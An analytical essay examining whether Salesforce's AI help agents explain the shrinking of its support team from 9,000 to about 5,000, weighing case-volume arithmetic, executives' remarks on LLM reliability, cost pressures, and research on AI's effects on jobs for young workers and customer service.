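Support conversations vary widely in length. If AI and people each handle half the conversations, but the average AI conversation saves a person five minutes and the average human case takes 45, AI does a tenth of the work. Similar satisfaction scores don't show that AI and human support are interchangeable, because AI agents mostly get the easier questions.

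Judging by Benioff's numbers, cases handled by people seem to take a long time. An average team of 7,000 handling 1.5 million conversations over nine months works out at about 214 per person, or roughly one per working day. If the AI agents' conversations had each needed as much work, the 77 percent they resolved would have occupied about 5,400 people, more than enough to justify the cut.

The fall in support cases suggests a much smaller reduction in staff. Stauber, who works on AI support at Salesforce, says the help agent is meant to increase the resolution rate and reduce the total number of support cases. Tableau reported that by mid-2025 case volume had fallen 5 percent since launch, while traffic to the help site had risen 2 percent. If every case takes the same effort, a team of 9,000 would need 450 fewer people to handle 5 percent fewer cases, or about 620 fewer after adjusting for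 the extra traffic.

Case volume is the better guide, since it measures the work that still reached people. For 5,000 people to handle 95 percent of the cases that 9,000 used to handle, each would have to do 71 percent more. AI could also help with that by summarising cases and drafting replies, and CRN's *Salesforce Q2 Earnings* says AI agents made the remaining support workers more productive. But a 71 percent gain would be very large, especially if the AI agents had taken the easy cases. Case volume may also have kept falling after mid-2025, although Benioff was already describing a team of 5,000 in August.

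In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research found clear limits in AI agents when they tested them on sales, service and pricing tasks in a simulated company. The best agents completed about 58 percent of tasks when the request came in a single message, but only about 35 percent when they had to get missing details from the user over several turns. They did much better at following a set workflow, succeeding more than 83 percent of the time on single-message requests.

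The benchmark tested models from the first half of 2025, so it is relevant to what agents could do while the support team was shrinking but is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Its tasks also differed from the help site's usual work, much of which is finding and explaining existing documentation.

### The report of declining trust in language models

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*.

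The main example came from Vivint, a home security company that uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint had instructed the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but sometimes it didn't. Wallstreetcn's *“Illusions” affect “reliability”!* (2025), a summary of the story, says that Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem by sending the survey with deterministic automation. It also quotes Agentforce's technology chief as saying that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight.

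Salesforce disputed that this was a retreat. Parulekar wrote the company's reply, *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025), which calls fixed rules "a step forward" because businesses need some actions to happen the same way every time. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that 90 percent consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare. Parulekar and Thattai both accept that models are unreliable at following long procedures. Adding rules is a sensible fix, and companies would probably want rules for routine steps even with a better model.

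The story was mostly about customers' deployments, but one passage concerned Salesforce's own help desk. When asked about a technical problem with Agentforce, the help agent had returned a list of blog links instead of asking for more information. The reporters took this as a sign that it was using language models less, though one poor response is weak evidence of a wider change. A spokesperson replied that the company had improved the agent's search and made its answers more specific, and expected resolved conversations to grow by 90 percent that fiscal year.

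The Tech Outlook ran a headline saying that Salesforce regretted firing 4,000 experienced staff, and later added the company's clarification to the article. Wallstreetcn and The Decoder don't support the headline's claim, since neither mentions an executive who regretted the cuts or any support workers whom Salesforce had hired back. Salesforce told Bacudo that it had not reconsidered any workforce decisions because of reliability problems.

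### Pressure to cut costs in 2025

Salesforce had financial reasons to shrink support regardless of AI. *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, published in a venture capital firm's FastForward, argued that the cuts might also reflect new pressure from activist investors. The share price had fallen 26 percent in 2025 by early September, according to the Daily Herald, and the company had just issued a disappointing sales forecast.

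On the September call, Salesforce announced a $20 billion increase in its share buyback programme and raised its forecast for adjusted operating margin to 34.1 percent. Washington, the finance chief, called being "agent-first" a key driver of long-term margin growth. Benioff listed a smaller support staff among the ways to "make more money and do better for your shareholders".

AI and cost-cutting could both have contributed to the reduction. AI agents free up some time, and managers then decide whether to use it to improve service, give people other work or reduce the team. Mitchell notes that ServiceNow, a rival, reportedly kept its support headcount steady even though its AI agents were deflecting 75 percent of queries. Salesforce chose to shrink its team, and by much more than the 5 percent fall in cases would justify. Unless AI had made the remaining support workers much faster, cost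 pressure probably explains more of the reduction than the help agent does.

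## The dispute over AI and jobs that followed

In July 2025, a few weeks before he gave the support figures, Benioff said in an interview at the AI for Good summit that the AI he had would not lead to "some huge mass layoff of white collar workers". He predicted a "radical augmentation of the workforce" instead. According to ITPro's *‘Humans must remain at the center of the story’*, he added that none of his customers had told him they were laying people off because of AI.

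Later that month, Benioff told Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment*, that he kept asking other chief executives "what AI are they using for these big layoffs?" He said language models were perhaps 50 or 60 percent accurate alone and about 90 percent accurate with Salesforce's data, so a person still had to check their work. He couldn't figure out how AI could replace people wholesale, he said, and somebody would need to explain it to him.

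Then came the podcast of 29 August, and the support team that had gone from 9,000 people to about 5,000.

### Whether Benioff contradicted himself

McCann (2025) called this a "stark contradiction" in *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*. Even before the podcast, Semjonova had pointed out in *Marc Benioff on AI Layoffs and Why Salesforce Says It's Different* that Salesforce's claim to be different rested on Benioff's word alone, and that the company had already cut 1,000 jobs that February.

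Benioff can reasonably argue that his July prediction and his August figure can both be true, because the first was about dismissals across the economy and the second was about the size of one team. One function can shrink while the rest of a company grows, and leaving a vacancy unfilled is not a layoff. He had said openly in July that Salesforce had stopped hiring support staff. In an article for the Financial Times, which ITPro summarises, he wrote that some jobs would "go away" and that thousands of employees had been redeployed across the company. Internal candidates filled 51 percent of the openings that Salesforce filled in the first quarter of 2025.

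The defence is weaker on growth, since Salesforce's headcount was roughly flat without its acquisitions. It is weaker still on what Benioff left out. Kahn asked him directly whether support workers were moving to other roles or whether the workforce was shrinking. He replied, "I'm constantly moving people around and reshaping the company", and went on to criticise executives for planting "scary narratives" about AI layoffs. By then much of the reduction had probably happened already, because a team could hardly lose 4,000 people in the few weeks before the podcast without a very visible layoff. (He also gave the 17 percent fall in support costs in this interview, so that figure dates from July at the latest and may miss savings from later departures.)

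So the statements are compatible, but anyone who heard only the July ones would have had the wrong idea about Salesforce's support team. McCann goes too far in the other direction by writing that technology alone eliminated the 4,000 positions. McCann's only evidence for that is Benioff's remarks, and the company statement at the end of the article describes redeployment and unfilled vacancies.

A more important problem with using layoffs as the test is that a company can cut jobs without them by not replacing people who resign, which leaves fewer openings for people looking for work. If thousands of companies did this, Benioff's prediction of no mass layoffs could come true while AI still made it much harder to find a job.

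### Scapegoats and graduates in 2026

In April 2026, two months after Salesforce denied replacing 4,000 roles with AI, Benioff said on Matt Berman's show *The Future Live* that it was too easy to make AI "the scapegoat" for layoffs. He called this "the lazy way out" for some chief executives. Business Today (2026) reports that he distinguished companies cutting jobs to pay for data centres from those reshaping their teams because of changes in AI. He described Salesforce's cuts as five years of "rebalancing" and said headcount had reached a record of more than 83,000. That figure includes Informatica's staff.

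Fisher (2026) wrote in *Is AI Really Behind the Tech Layoff Wave?* that the remarks would "raise an eyebrow or two" among people who run contact centres. Benioff had, after all, given the industry its best-known example of a support team shrinking because of AI.

Later in April, Benioff announced on X that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 new graduates and interns to work on Agentforce and other AI products. He was replying to a post about improved entry-level hiring figures by David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser. Angelo asked Salesforce for details for *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs* (2026), but a spokesperson had nothing to add to the post.

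A thousand people is about 1.2 percent of the company's workforce. Benioff did not say how many of them were interns, who usually leave after a few months, or how many graduates and interns Salesforce had hired the year before. Without an earlier figure, the plan could be an increase, a cut or an ordinary year's intake. Salesforce could also carry it out while keeping its number of engineers flat. The announcement does suggest that Salesforce had not given up on junior staff altogether. IBM also said in February that it was tripling its entry-level hiring, including in software development.

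### Amodei's forecast and the AI-washing argument

Benioff was most clearly disagreeing with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei warned in an interview with Axios that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He argued that companies building the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

Amodei and Benioff both sell AI, so each has a commercial reason for his position. Amodei's warning about lost jobs also promotes the technology as capable, and Benioff's promise of augmentation is easier for a customer's staff to accept. Amodei's forecast runs to about 2030, so employment data from 2026 can't refute it. Benioff's argument depended on how accurate models were in mid-2025. He told Kahn that a future model might be more accurate. Greater accuracy would weaken his reason for keeping a person in the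 loop.

Other observers think AI has been getting too much of the blame. They argue that employers are "AI-washing", or crediting AI for job cuts that had other causes, because investors prefer a story about new technology to one about overhiring or weak sales. Amazon's mass layoffs coincided with a push into AI, but the company attributed them to an effort to reduce bureaucracy (Fortune, 2026). Angelo reports that Oracle and Meta cut staff to offset their spending on AI. In those two cases, AI contributed to the cuts because of its expense, not because it replaced the workers.

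A survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers gives a rough idea of how often employers cite AI when they plan to hire less. It found that 11.4 percent of employers planned to hire fewer people from the class of 2026, and just under 16 percent of those cited AI, or about 1.8 percent of all employers surveyed. Overall, employers planned to increase hiring by 5.6 percent. The survey covers plans for hiring graduates, not layoffs, and employers may not know or admit how much AI affected their plans.

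Some companies explicitly attribute job cuts to AI. Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut 40 percent of its workforce in February 2026, citing efficiency gains from AI. Dorsey said other chief executives would follow.

Salesforce fits the AI-washing argument unusually well in one respect, since it sells the AI agents it credited for the job cuts. But it later denied that the agents had replaced 4,000 roles, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to advertise them. More likely, the figure was useful with investors and customers but became a liability once the headlines were about people losing their jobs.

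### Young workers in exposed jobs

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson takes a position between Amodei's and Benioff's. He has found that employment has fallen among junior workers in jobs where AI mostly automates tasks, but has held steady or grown where people use AI to help with their work, especially among experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the main evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, divided them into five groups, and tracked employment in each by age.

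Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the three least exposed groups rose about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

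Customer service is one occupation that follows this pattern. Using the same payroll data, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that employment of young customer service representatives declined while employment of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew.

AI may not have caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and graduates may have had a hard few years for other reasons. The table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, using a longer-running sample of firms. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

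| Adjusted for | Difference (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation for the slump in technology hiring, barely changes the gap. Adjusting for education halves it and leaves it statistically uncertain. But that adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge both possibilities. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also note that some of the divergence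 predates generative AI and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The most useful finding for Salesforce is that the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, without dismissing or losing more of them. Rates of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Salesforce says something very similar happened in support, where it stopped replacing people who left. Its account is more plausible because it fits a common pattern.

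Benioff described a 44 percent fall in an entire Salesforce team within a year, whereas the 19 percent shortfall among the youngest workers built up over three and a half years. Averages across thousands of firms hide some extreme cases, and Salesforce may be one. But if AI alone caused that fall, its effect at Salesforce was far larger than these data show for a typical employer.

Other research also points to hiring rather than layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations weren't losing jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, cite at least one exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence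 of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California, where Salesforce is based.

### Why the economy-wide figures look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for disruption on a much larger scale. Its researchers explained on the website of Brookings, a think tank, that they track how the share of workers in each type of job has changed since ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most exposed to it should be shrinking as a share of employment. In 2025, with 33 months of data, the researchers found that the mix of jobs had stayed broadly stable.

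The lab reached much the same conclusion in its analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the introduction of AI at work.

The Yale analysis is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by autumn 2026. It is almost no evidence about Salesforce, though some people cite it to show that the company was AI washing. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 4,000 jobs are 0.0025 percent of the total, and some of Salesforce's support jobs were abroad. Even if a hundred companies had each cut 4,000 American jobs, that would be only 0.25 percent of the country's jobs. Losses concentrated in customer service would be easier to spot in the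 occupational mix than in total employment.

Studies of new graduates fall between these two scales, and they appear to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates with the most exposed degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. They compared that summer with earlier ones, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

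Both results can be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, while the Census paper's result is for those with the most exposed degrees. The Census researchers also attribute part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost a lot of income but doesn't count as unemployed. Unemployment is therefore a poor measure of the harm from a hiring slowdown.

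A research review on the Brookings website calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too cautious about hiring, since payroll records and the Cleveland Fed's analysis show the same pattern. It is fair about the cause, because none of these studies can yet separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed after 2022.

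### Customer support at other companies

The older experiment in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the closest to Salesforce's situation. It covered 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. Workers with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

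With a 15 percent productivity gain, a company could handle the same number of cases with about 13 percent fewer people (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). Salesforce's case volume fell by 5 percent, so its remaining 5,000 support workers would each have needed to handle about 71 percent more cases than before (0.95 × 9,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.71). The comparison isn't exact, since the assistant used an early language model and, unlike Agentforce, never answered customers by itself. Still, the comparison makes it harder to believe that help with drafting and summarising could have produced most of the increase in cases per worker that Salesforce needed in 2025.

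The Philippines is one of the main destinations for outsourced support work. Salesforce expects AI to take over repetitive tasks in the country's outsourcing industry while employees move to more complex ones (Calimag, 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*). Benioff made the same prediction about his own staff in July 2025.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual comparison for what happens after such a cut. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Like Salesforce, it relied heavily on attrition and a hiring freeze to shrink its workforce. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the AI assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always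 reach a human. Its experience suggests that a company can automate a large share of conversations and still cut too many people, though Salesforce has made no admission like Siemiatkowski's.
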